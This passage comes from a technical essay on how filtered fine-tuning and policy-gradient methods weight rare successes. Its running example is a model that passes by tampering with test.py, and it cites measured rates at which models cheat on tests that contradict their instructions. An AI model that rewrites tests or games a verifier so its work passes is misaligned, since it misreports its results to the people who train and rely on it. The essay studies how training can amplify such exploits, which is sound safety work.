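Everything so far assumes that the trainer averages within each prompt before combining prompts. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning often puts the accepted rollouts from all prompts into one dataset and weights them equally instead, so each success has a weight of one divided by the total number of successes across all prompts.

The first gradient step on a pooled dataset is the REINFORCE sum divided by the total number of successes instead of the total number of rollouts. Each divisor is the same for every prompt, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in length.

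Suppose the easy prompt yields 32 successes and the hard prompt yields one. In a pooled dataset, every success has a coefficient of 1/33, so the hard prompt contributes 3% of the update. With per-prompt averaging, the hard prompt contributes half of the update, so its one success counts 32 times as much as each success on the easy prompt.

In a pooled dataset, an accepted cheat becomes a complete training example, but so does every other success, and at the first step the cheat has the same relative weight as it would under REINFORCE. GRPO gives rare successes more relative weight than a pooled filter does. In this example, GRPO assigns an advantage of √63, or about 7.9, to the lone success and 1 to each success on the easy prompt.

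Many filtered pipelines fall between pooling all successes and averaging them within each prompt. Keeping one randomly chosen accepted rollout per prompt has the same expected effect as averaging, because every solved prompt contributes one example. With ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem, the easy prompt would contribute ten examples and the hard prompt one. This 10:1 ratio lies between 32:1 for pooling and 1:1 for per-prompt averaging. DART-Math's proportional quotas go beyond equal weighting by giving the hardest problems more examples than the easy ones.

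The same choice arises in policy gradient methods. Tajwar and colleagues divide by the mean reward on each prompt and contrast this with earlier work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who divide by the mean reward of the whole batch. Like pooling, dividing by the batch mean does not change the balance between prompts.

Pooling matches REINFORCE only on the first step, and further steps pull the model towards its original distribution over successes. Russo proves that fitting that distribution perfectly gives the best first-order improvement within a limit on χ² divergence, a measure of change that heavily penalizes making rare actions common, and so calls the method conservative. If a model chooses evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, a perfect fit raises its success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

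The data determine the limit on the update, and that limit is loose when success is rare and depends on the model's choices. If a whole answer is treated as one action, Russo's formula gives a limit of (1−p)/p, which is 999 at p = 0.001. That is enough to move all of the probability onto accepted answers. The method is conservative in that it never changes the model by more than the measured improvement justifies, but a successful exploit counts as improvement.

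### Policy-gradient methods that use 1/p on purpose

Researchers have recently built weighting by 1/p into on-policy methods because they want rare successes to count for more, so moving from offline filtering to on-policy training does not necessarily remove it.

MaxRL, from Tajwar and colleagues, is an on-policy method that changes one line of GRPO to divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. A lone success among 64 samples then has an advantage of 63 and a coefficient of 63/64, almost the same as in the plain average over successes. Each failure has a coefficient of −1/64.

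Their argument for this weighting uses *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They show that the success-averaged update equals

∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + … + (1/N) ∇pass@N

REINFORCE uses only the first term. The later terms reward the model for solving a problem occasionally, which matters to a user who can sample many answers and check them. The formula also means that extra rollouts only make the estimate less noisy in REINFORCE, while in MaxRL they also change the objective and raise the maximum weight of a rare success.

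The reported gains are large on some tasks:

- In a maze task with a million training mazes and a model of about 3 million parameters, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per prompt did better than RLOO with 128. (RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares each rollout with the mean of the others.) GRPO with 128 rollouts trailed MaxRL with 16.
- On GSM8K, with a 360-million-parameter model and up to 50 passes over the same problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them at about 30 and reached a higher peak.
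- For Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts each, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main test sets. It needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO's coverage, given a perfect verifier to pick out the right answers.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, trained the smaller Qwen3 model with MaxRL on logic puzzles, starting from near-zero accuracy. After 1,000 steps, its pass@k, averaged over several values of k, had risen by 71.9 percentage points. The run had no competing objective, so it shows only that MaxRL can build on initially rare successes.

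*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to rewards that can take any value between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, treats every possible threshold as a pass mark and maximizes the log-probability of exceeding it, averaged over thresholds. In practice, each threshold has one unit of credit, which the rollouts above it share equally.

Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts score 0.5 and one scores 1. All 16 split the credit for the lower half of the scale equally, so each gets 0.5/16, or about 0.031. The top rollout also gets all the credit for the upper half, for a total of 0.531. It has 17 times the weight of each other rollout, compared with twice the weight under REINFORCE. An exploit that outscores honest work would get the same extra weight, even without a filter.

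TailRL's results show why someone might accept that risk. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to rewrite C++ programs to run faster, and its reward was the speed-up if the new program passed all tests. At the start, 74.4% of its attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model ended up copying the input program, which is always correct and earns a reward of 1. With TailRL, it reached a mean reward of 2.92. On the test problems, its best program out of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

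Copying the input is itself a common shortcut that earns a modest reward. Giving extra weight to rare high scores helped the model avoid it. If a model had a rare shortcut with a high reward, the same weighting would reinforce it.

TailRL also helped most where good rollouts were scarce. In a maze task, Ramasubramanian and colleagues started from models that found a shortest path in 0.01% to 1% of attempts. TailRL learned even when it started from the weakest of these models, while GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from it. When the starting success rate was higher, the methods performed similarly. On a task that required clicking the right element of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on a single attempt, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed only 8 attempts to match what RLOO achieved with 1,024.

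### Whether any one weighting is better

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) uses an adjustable weight, p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives REINFORCE, γ = 1 gives log p, and larger values favor hard prompts even more. Zheng derives how far each setting moves the model for a given number of successes. With one success among 64 rollouts, the multiplier on its gradient is 1/64 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 32.5 at γ = 2. Above γ = 1, the weight is no longer capped at N. At γ = 2, it approaches 2,080 for a very rare success.

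At γ = 1, an update based on one success is as large as an update that averages 50, but it is noisier because nothing averages out the peculiarities of the single rollout. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, the prompts and the noise, and that there is no general reason to expect 1 to be optimal. That work is purely theoretical, but experiments by other groups suggest the same.

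Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many weightings on coding and mathematics with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. On software-engineering tasks, they measured how quickly the failure rate falls as the number of attempts grows. REINFORCE-style weighting lowered this slope from the base model's 0.39 to 0.34, so extra attempts became less useful. MaxRL nearly preserved it at 0.37, which supports the case for 1/p. But on competitive programming, the best pass@100 came from weightings that concentrate on moderately hard problems, with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4. Decugis and colleagues explain that the signal from very hard problems comes from very few samples, and that the problems still unsolved late in training are often noisy or out of reach. Their method therefore shifts weight towards easier problems as the model improves. *CurveRL* (2026)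 also adapts its weights, based on the distribution of pass rates across prompts.

Smaller comparisons show little or no gain in single-attempt accuracy. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports 24.81% on mathematics for REINFORCE and 23.99% for MaxRL, although MaxRL solved more problems with several attempts. *ANCORA* (2026) divides by the mean reward, so one success among 8 rollouts counts 8 times as much as under REINFORCE. In early runs without proper controls, this made no large or consistent difference compared with dividing by the standard deviation.

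Davis and Recht doubt that there is a general answer, and see no reason in principle to prefer any function of p to p itself. With a single question, maximizing any increasing function of p is the same problem. With many questions and a flexible enough model, all these functions have the same optimum, where the model gives only accepted answers. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, where the better option varies by task.

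The argument about the shared optimum is convincing, but real training stops long before reaching it, and the experiments show that the weighting affects which problems the model learns along the way. A model can also reach this optimum by rewriting test.py every time, which gives the same pass rate of 1 as always solving the arithmetic.

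## Why rare successes are more often false

Extra weight for rare successes is useful as long as those successes are honest. A filter has only the verifier's decision to go on, and the verifier accepts exploits and honest successes alike. On any one prompt, the expected share of exploits among the accepted rollouts is therefore

h / (h + s)

Suppose the model tampers with the tests once in a thousand attempts on every prompt, so that h = 0.001 throughout, and only the honest success rate varies:

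| Honest success rate s | Exploits among accepted rollouts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

The model cheats at the same rate per attempt in all four rows. On the easy prompt, about 500 honest solutions accompany each exploit and dominate the update. On the prompt with s = 0, there are no honest solutions to dilute the exploit.

### Rare on the prompt, or rare among the successes

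The usual complaint about filtered fine-tuning is that the model was very unlikely to produce the cheat and training takes no account of this. That runs together two different probabilities. Averaging over a prompt's successes cancels the rarity of success on that prompt, which is p. It does not cancel the rarity of the exploit among those successes, which is h/p. If we split the expected update from the last section into its two parts, we get

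[1 − (1−p)^N] · [ (h/p) · g_exploit + (s/p) · g_honest ]

where g_exploit and g_honest are the average gradients of an exploit and of an honest success. With 64 rollouts and h = 0.001, the number that multiplies g_exploit is:

| Method | Easy prompt (s = 0.5) | Unsolvable prompt (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| GRPO | 0.002 | 0.0078 |
| Average over successes | 0.002 | 0.062 |

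Averaging over successes pushes towards the exploit no harder than GRPO does on the easy prompt. It does push harder on the unsolvable prompt, because every success there is an exploit and gets the full weight of a rare success.

The share of exploits in the training data depends heavily on the mix of problems. Suppose a trainer samples 64 rollouts for each of 1,000 easy prompts and 1,000 unsolvable ones, with h = 0.001 on all of them. Each group yields about 64 exploits. If the trainer pools every accepted rollout, the data also includes 32,000 honest solutions, so exploits make up 0.4% of it. If the trainer instead keeps one accepted rollout per solved prompt, the easy prompts contribute 1,000 examples, about two of them exploits, and the unsolvable prompts contribute about 62 examples, all of them exploits, which raises the share to 6%.

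### What the number of attempts reveals

A trainer cannot observe s, because the verifier reports only passes and failures, but the number of attempts a problem needed is evidence about s. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) work this out for mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In the standard pipeline they criticize, the trainer samples N answers to each problem and pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one.

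Let α be the probability that an answer is correct and ε the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect one. The verifier accepts every correct answer by assumption. The probability that an accepted answer is false is then

Ψ = (1−α)ε / [α + (1−α)ε]

This is h/(h + s) again, with s = α and h = (1−α)ε.

N does not appear in the formula, so taking more samples on a single problem does not change the share of false positives. But N does affect which problems get into the training set. A problem that the model passes half the time gets in with two samples, while one it passes once in sixteen attempts usually needs many more. Rao and colleagues prove that if a problem yields exactly one accepted answer in N attempts, the expected probability that this answer is false rises strictly with N.

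The proof is Bayesian and starts by treating every value of α between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If ρ is the pass rate, the probability of one success in N attempts is proportional to ρ(1−ρ)^(N−1). Each further failure multiplies this by (1−ρ), which reduces it most when the pass rate is high. More failures therefore make low values of α more likely, and Ψ is larger when α is lower.

These assumptions also imply that a lone success is false with expected probability Nε/(1 + Nε). If the verifier accepts 2% of incorrect answers (ε = 0.02), this probability is 4% at N = 2, 14% at N = 8, 24% at N = 16 and 56% at N = 64. The probability is 50% when N = 1/ε.

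### The human check

Rao and colleagues tested the prediction by sampling up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and accepting any whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. A problem went into a group with a larger budget only if it had no accepted answer under the smaller one. Three people with mathematics PhDs then judged 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each.

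| Share of accepted answers judged false | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be due to chance. The increase from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't. Both judge models show the same upward trend, but they found at most about half as many false answers as the experts did. Using either model to clean the data would have left most of the false positives, including on the problems where they were most common.

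More than a quarter of the accepted answers were false even on problems that needed only two attempts. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, reports a similar result for school-level word problems, where about 34% of solutions with a correct answer failed automatic checks of their steps.

### Corrupted labels

Rao and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew which successes were false. They replaced the reference answers to 20% of the problems with 0 and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for four rounds. On those problems the verifier rejects the right answer, so s is essentially zero and almost every accepted answer is false.

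The pipeline found an answer matching the corrupted label in 4.3% of cases with two samples per problem and in 28.1% with 16. This is close to what would be expected from repeated sampling alone. If each attempt has a 2.2% chance of answering 0, two attempts succeed 4.3% of the time and 16 attempts about 30% of the time. The extra attempts are enough to explain the increase, without the model becoming any more likely to answer 0 on each attempt.

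The effect on accuracy was not what this would suggest:

| Average accuracy with 20% corrupted labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples per problem | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| 16 samples per problem | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |

The run that collected far more false positives was more accurate, and the run with two samples per problem fell below the untrained model's 17.9%. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data, since two samples per problem produced 3,722 training pairs and 16 produced 14,823. That is plausible, but it means the experiment shows how easily a large sample yields false positives without showing that they reduced accuracy much. With clean labels and the number of pairs fixed at 5,000, accuracy was 21.3% with two samples per problem and 21.4% with 16.

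The paper's own method, PACE, takes two samples and, if both fail, shows the model the correct answer and has it rewrite a failed attempt. It matched corrupted labels in 4.9% of cases and finished the noisy runs at 20.4%.

Rare successes have another drawback, even with a perfect verifier, because the model has to change more to learn from them. Rao and colleagues show that raising the success rate on a problem from 1/N to a target η requires a change in the model, measured by KL divergence, of at least roughly η · log N. In their runs with clean labels, the divergence rose from 0.0031 at N = 2 to 0.0071 at N = 16, although the larger sample also supplied about three times as many training pairs.

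### From lucky guesses to deliberate cheating

Rao and colleagues train with DPO on preference pairs, and their false positives are mostly lucky guesses and flawed derivations in mathematics. The argument about selection concerns only which answers pass a verifier, so it applies equally to any filter that keeps accepted answers. Their accuracy results are harder to transfer to ordinary fine-tuning, which does not push down rejected answers as DPO does.

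The weak point is the assumption that ε is the same for every problem. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, since a random guess passes a multiple-choice question far more often than an open one. If wrong answers were much less likely to pass on hard problems than on easy ones, h would fall along with s, and the false share might not rise.

The share of passes that are false clearly rises in some settings. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled 200 solutions to each problem in the HumanEval coding benchmark. They used its original tests as the verifier and a much larger test suite to identify which accepted programs were wrong. The more attempts they allowed before a first pass, the more often that pass was false. Each sample is independent of the last, so they attribute the increase, as Rao and colleagues do,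 to the easy tasks dropping out after a few attempts and the hard ones remaining. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. In mathematics, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions line by line and found that flawed reasoning behind correct answers was more common on harder benchmarks.

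The best counterevidence comes from real software repositories. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks that each pair a reported issue with hidden tests from the change that fixed it. Using tasks that had survived the audit, they drew eight attempts per task from a 9-billion-parameter model and examined the 1,854 distinct patches that passed. They counted a patch as false only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By that strict standard, 26.1% were false. The share did not rise steadily as tasks got harder, and it stayed between 19% and 36% whether the model passed a task once in eight attempts or every time.

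A likely reason is that these false positives are near misses. A patch that fixes the reported case but breaks a neighbouring one takes most of the skill of a correct fix, so h falls as s falls and the ratio stays roughly constant. Overwriting test.py doesn't take that skill, so for tampering it is more natural to assume that h is constant, in which case the share of exploits should rise as problems get harder. h could even rise on harder problems, because agents may cheat more after honest attempts fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found a small effect of this kind on tasks with contradictory tests, where letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

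### Tasks with no honest solution

A Countdown task with the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and a target of 100 has no honest solution, because the largest value an expression can reach is 48. Any rollout that passes has tampered with the files, but it enters the kept set as a solution to a very hard problem. Quota sampling makes this worse because it keeps drawing rollouts until one passes.

Nobody would set this task on purpose, but trainers collect thousands of tasks and check them only lightly. In SWE-Gym, a task qualifies if the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them. A task can therefore qualify even if its tests require behavior that the issue doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues used two families of language models to look for such tests and write alternative fixes that followed the issue, then ran the tests on those fixes. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test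 that rejected a reasonable fix.

These tasks are more common where a filter finds few successes. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. One issue asked for an error when a user removes a permission that does not exist, but the test also required an exact error message that the issue did not give. The model failed all eight attempts at this task. After Zhang and colleagues added the wording to the issue, it succeeded in seven of eight.

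Other collections look similar, though most of the figures mix different kinds of fault:

- OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% were flawed. The figure applies to those difficult problems and not to the whole benchmark.
- OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, are broken. The faults include tests that contradict the instructions, but also tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass.
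- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the revised edition of that benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks.
- *Veritas* (2026) reports that 27 of 82 graders in Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark for agents, accepted a wrong output or rejected a correct one.

Unscreened training pools also contain many tasks that models never solve. In the pool that *LEGO-RL* (2026) screened for coding agents, 72.7% of tasks were never solved. *Endless Terminals* (2026) discarded about half of its automatically generated tasks because o3 failed all 16 attempts. An unsolved task may just be hard, so these figures are upper limits on the share of impossible tasks. Developers screen for faulty tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting several million candidate tasks to nearly one million, and removing more when new reward hacks appeared during training.

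Most broken tasks can still sometimes be solved honestly. For example, a test that requires one specific wording rejects most honest fixes but accepts the few that happen to match. This lowers s but keeps it above zero, so h/(h + s) rises.

The number of exploits such tasks produce depends on h, which Zhong and colleagues measured directly. They changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, told models to follow the instructions, and counted every pass as a cheat. With one expected value changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench and 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. At 76%, the exploit is no longer rare. A pooled filter would collect dozens of copies from 64 attempts, and policy gradient would reinforce it just as readily.

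The models in that experiment could read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero. The SWE-Gym tests are also hidden, and the impossible-looking tasks there mostly provided no training signal. When Zhang and colleagues trained on SWE-Gym with GRPO, the never-solved tasks with faulty tests earned a reward in only 0.8% of attempts. These tasks made up 11.1% of the groups of rollouts but only 0.9% of the groups in which rewards differed, and GRPO learns only from groups with differing rewards.

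Training on the few successes from these tasks can still reinforce the wrong behavior. One issue asked for paged results from a single function, but the tests also required them from a second function that the issue never mentioned. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the issue asked and failed only the test of the second function. One attempt changed both functions and passed. This was hardly cheating, but a filter would have kept that attempt as the task's only example and discarded the 30 that followed the instructions.

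## What repeated passes and rounds do to an exploit

The trainer usually makes several passes over the filtered samples, and expert iteration repeats the whole cycle of sampling, filtering and training. Depending on the procedure, this repetition can turn a small increase in an exploit's frequency into regular use or make the exploit disappear.

### Several passes over one exploit

In a simplified example, a prompt has two possible outcomes. The model either tampers with test.py, with probability 0.001, or fails. It has one adjustable score per outcome and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do for tokens. With a convenient step size, training on one copy of the tampering raises the log-odds of tampering by 1 − π, where π is its current probability.

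The first copy of the exploit takes 1,000 rollouts to appear on average, whichever method the trainer uses. Filtered fine-tuning keeps that copy and trains on it again in each pass, so the probability of tampering rises to 0.003 after one pass, 0.05 after four and 0.56 after eight, with no further sampling. REINFORCE with the same step size discards the copy after one update, so it needs seven more copies, each from a new rollout, to reach 0.56. Collecting them takes about 590 more rollouts on average.

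So in this example reuse saves a little over a third of the sampling, which is less than one might expect. Avoiding the wait for another copy, as a fixed dataset does, probably matters more. In a real run, some of those 590 rollouts would be honest successes, on this prompt and others, and training on them could make tampering less likely again before the next copy turned up.

The kept set also limits how much repeated training can amplify an exploit. If it holds 32 honest solutions and one exploit, training endlessly on that prompt alone raises the exploit's probability to one in 33, or about 3%, which is 30 times its original value. If the prompt has no honest successes, the limit is 100%.

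### Fine-tuning as policy gradient with a reward of 1/π

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the effect of a fixed example in another way in *On the Generalization of SFT* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). For a stored answer y*, the supervised gradient is ∇log π(y*|x). Multiplying and dividing by π turns it into an average over the model's own rollouts:

∇log π(y*|x) = Σ π(y|x) · [1(y = y*) / π(y|x)] · ∇log π(y|x), summed over all answers y

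The indicator 1(y = y*) is 1 for the stored answer and 0 for any other answer. The right-hand side is the REINFORCE gradient for a model that receives a reward of 1/π(y*|x) when it reproduces the stored answer exactly. If the stored answer has probability 0.001, the reward is 1,000.

This looks like a proof that fine-tuning overweights rare exploits, but Wu and colleagues have in mind a dataset of expert demonstrations, which contains the same answers whatever the model would have written. A kept set comes from the model itself. An answer with probability 0.001 receives a thousandfold weight, but it also enters the data a thousandth as often as a certain one. If π_old is the model that wrote the rollouts, the average contribution of an accepted answer y is

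π_old(y|x) · [1 / π(y|x)] · ∇π(y|x)

On the first pass, the model has barely moved, so π is nearly equal to π_old. The factors π_old and 1/π nearly cancel, leaving approximately ∇π, as in REINFORCE. From the second pass on, if the exploit is in the dataset, the trainer reuses it without a new draw, so nothing offsets the factor 1/π.

Later in training the comparison reverses. The push from a stored exploit stays roughly constant while the exploit is rare, but the average push from fresh sampling grows with the exploit's probability, because the model produces more copies. A bound that Qin and Springenberg published in 2025 expresses the same relation. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) summarizes their result: fine-tuning on filtered data raises a lower bound on the expected reward, and the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the one that produced the data. *Anchored Supervised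 Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the bound from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The two sides are equal at u = 1, but at u = 10 the left side is 10 and the right side is only 3.3, so fine-tuning pushes an already amplified answer up much less than policy gradient does. Reusing data therefore makes the most difference while an exploit is rare.

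Wu and colleagues also argue that the factor 1/π makes gradients excessively large when the model assigns an answer low probability. That is true relative to ∇π but can mislead, since the ratio is large mainly because the policy-gradient step is so small. In a softmax, one example moves the score of its own token by at most one step size, and policy gradient would on average move it by only a fraction π of that.

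Dynamic fine-tuning removes the factor by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's current probability. One test of the method used rejection sampling. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions and was then trained on the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 35.4% with dynamic fine-tuning and 32.0% with GRPO. The factor clearly matters for accuracy, but the experiment did not measure exploits.

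Weighting by the probability of the whole answer did not work, because such probabilities are so small that almost no training signal remained. The model started at 15.9% and ended at 15.8%. In a tampering answer, weighting by token shrinks the push towards the unlikely decision to open test.py but leaves nearly full weight on the predictable code that follows. The method also reinforces whatever the model already favors, so it would presumably strengthen an exploit that was already common. On factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while the reweighted version lowered it to 30.1%.

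### Clipping limits how far one batch can raise a token

Policy-gradient trainers also reuse data when they take several steps on one batch, but most of them clip the updates. The rule comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method from which GRPO takes it. Let r be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and let A be its advantage. The trainer maximizes

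min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. If A is positive, the expression stops growing once r passes 1 + ε. The token then contributes no gradient for the rest of the batch.

*DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how clipping holds back rare tokens. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. A token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. To raise the probability of opening test.py from 0.001 to 0.5 in steps of at most 20%, the trainer would need at least 35 batches, each with a fresh copy of the exploit. Filtered fine-tuning has no such limit, and in the example above it reached 0.5 in eight passes over one copy.

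Clipping protects less than this suggests. At the first step on a new batch, r is 1, so clipping has no effect and a large step can overshoot the limit. Trainers who make one update per batch, as Shao and colleagues did for DeepSeekMath, therefore get no protection from it. The limit also applies to each token separately. An exploit that is rare because of one unlikely token can become 20% more likely per batch, but if its low probability is spread over ten tokens, it can become 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, times as likely.

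Clipping also holds back rare honest reasoning, so trainers have loosened it. The DAPO system raises the upper limit to 0.28. Its report credits this change, one of several added cumulatively, with more varied answers and a rise from 36% to 38% on a mathematics competition. *UP* (2026) argues that even with this limit, a token with probability 0.01 stops receiving gradient at 0.0128, and *BandPO* (2026) that the permitted increase shrinks towards zero along with the token's probability. Both propose looser treatment of unlikely tokens. A looser limit also lets an exploit grow faster if it starts with a rare token.

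GRPO stops reinforcing an exploit on a prompt once every rollout succeeds, because the advantages fall to zero. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the ordinary supervised update as static and uniform, with no adjustment for how often the model already succeeds. Further supervised passes over the data therefore keep fitting the exploit on prompts where GRPO would have stopped.

### Rounds with a pass-or-fail verifier

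The calculations for repeated rounds are simplest for an idealized model that learns one prompt at a time, with no transfer from other prompts. They show the direction in which each procedure changes a model's behavior but do not predict how fast a real model changes.

Suppose first that the kept set is unlimited and the model fits it perfectly. Each accepted answer's probability is divided by p, so h becomes h/(h + s), s becomes s/(h + s), and the ratio h/s stays the same. With h = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the model then cheats in about 1% of rollouts and solves the problem honestly in about 99%. A second round changes nothing, because every rollout already passes. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. When a model repeatedly retrains on samples selected by reward, it converges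 to its original distribution restricted to the answers with the highest reward. If exploits and honest successes earn the same reward, they keep their original proportions.

A real kept set is small, so chance enters. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) studies simple text models that train on their own output, and shows that rare words behave like rare genes in a small population. This is the Wright-Fisher model of population genetics, in which, as *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) explains, one variant eventually takes over and the others disappear, even if none has an advantage. If a variant has share μ and the next generation consists of M samples, then

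- its expected share in the next generation is still μ,
- the variance of that share is μ(1 − μ)/M,
- and the chance of losing it altogether in one round is (1 − μ)^M.

If an exploit makes up 0.2% of the successes on a prompt and the trainer keeps 32 successes per round, there is a 94% chance (0.998³²) that none of the 32 is the exploit. A model that fits that kept set perfectly never produces the exploit again. In the other 6% of cases, the kept set usually contains one copy of the exploit, which raises its share to 3%. Later rounds move the share up or down at random until it reaches zero or 100%. Because the expected share stays at 0.2% throughout, the exploit has a 0.2% chance of reaching 100% and otherwise disappears.

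That is a small risk on one prompt, but over 10,000 independent prompts it amounts to about 20 takeovers. In population genetics, a rare variant typically needs about 2M rounds to take over, which is 64 here, and most pipelines run only a few. Keeping one random success per prompt completes the process in a single round. Neural networks do not behave quite like this, because they never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so an exploit that has disappeared from the data can in principle return.

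Policy gradient does not preserve the ratio even with unlimited samples. In the softmax model, an average REINFORCE step changes the score of each answer in proportion to its probability times (R − p). For one exploit and one honest success, this gives

rate of change of log(h/s) = (h − s)(1 − p)

Whichever is rarer, the exploit or the honest solution, falls further behind, because training reinforces an answer less when the model produces it less often. The table tracks a model with three possible answers (an exploit, an honest solution and a failure) until the model passes 99% of the time.

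| Starting probabilities | Exploit's share of successes at the start | After exact fitting | After policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.001, s = 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| h = 0.001, s = 0.001 | 50% | 50% | 50%, but unstable |
| h = 0.001, s = 0.0001 | 91% | 91% | 99.96% |

In the first row, exact fitting raises the exploit from 0.1% of all rollouts to 1%, while policy gradient reduces it to 0.03%. In this idealized setting, policy gradient is therefore the safer method on a problem that the model can often solve. In the last row, cheating is the easier way to pass, and policy gradient almost eliminates the honest solution.

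Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) reach the same result for GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, where the expected change in the log-ratio of two accepted answers is proportional to the gap between their probabilities. In a toy environment with three correct answers, GRPO concentrated on the answer that was most likely at the start, or on an arbitrary one when all three started out equally likely. They also note that an answer with a probability far below 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts per prompt, hardly ever appears in a batch and so cannot recover. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) cites several other analyses of this self-reinforcing effect (RLVR is reinforcement learning with an automatic verifier).

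The contrast in the table depends on how closely the trainer fits each kept set, not on filtering alone. The ratio holds only if the model fits each kept set fully. A filtered method that takes one small step per round moves in the same average direction as REINFORCE, so the rarer success falls behind there too.

The calculation also treats all honest solutions as one answer. Suppose the model solves a problem honestly half the time, using 1,000 different solutions equally often, and cheats with probability 0.001, always with the same text. Each honest solution has a probability of 0.0005, half that of the exploit, so the exploit becomes more likely relative to each of them. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each answer as a cluster of solutions with the same underlying strategy. This is reasonable if training on one solution also makes similar ones more likely, but how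 far that holds varies by task.

### When the wrong answer starts ahead

The last row of the table resembles a problem that long predates current language models. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to turn written instructions into programs that move figures around a scene. One instruction is to move a man with a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. The checker compared only the final scene with the correct one, so a program that moves the person in the red shirt to position 1 passes if he is also the man with the yellow hat and position 1 is the spot left of the woman, even though the program ignores the instruction. Guu and colleagues call such programs spurious. They found at least 1,600 passing programs per example on average, almost all of them spurious.

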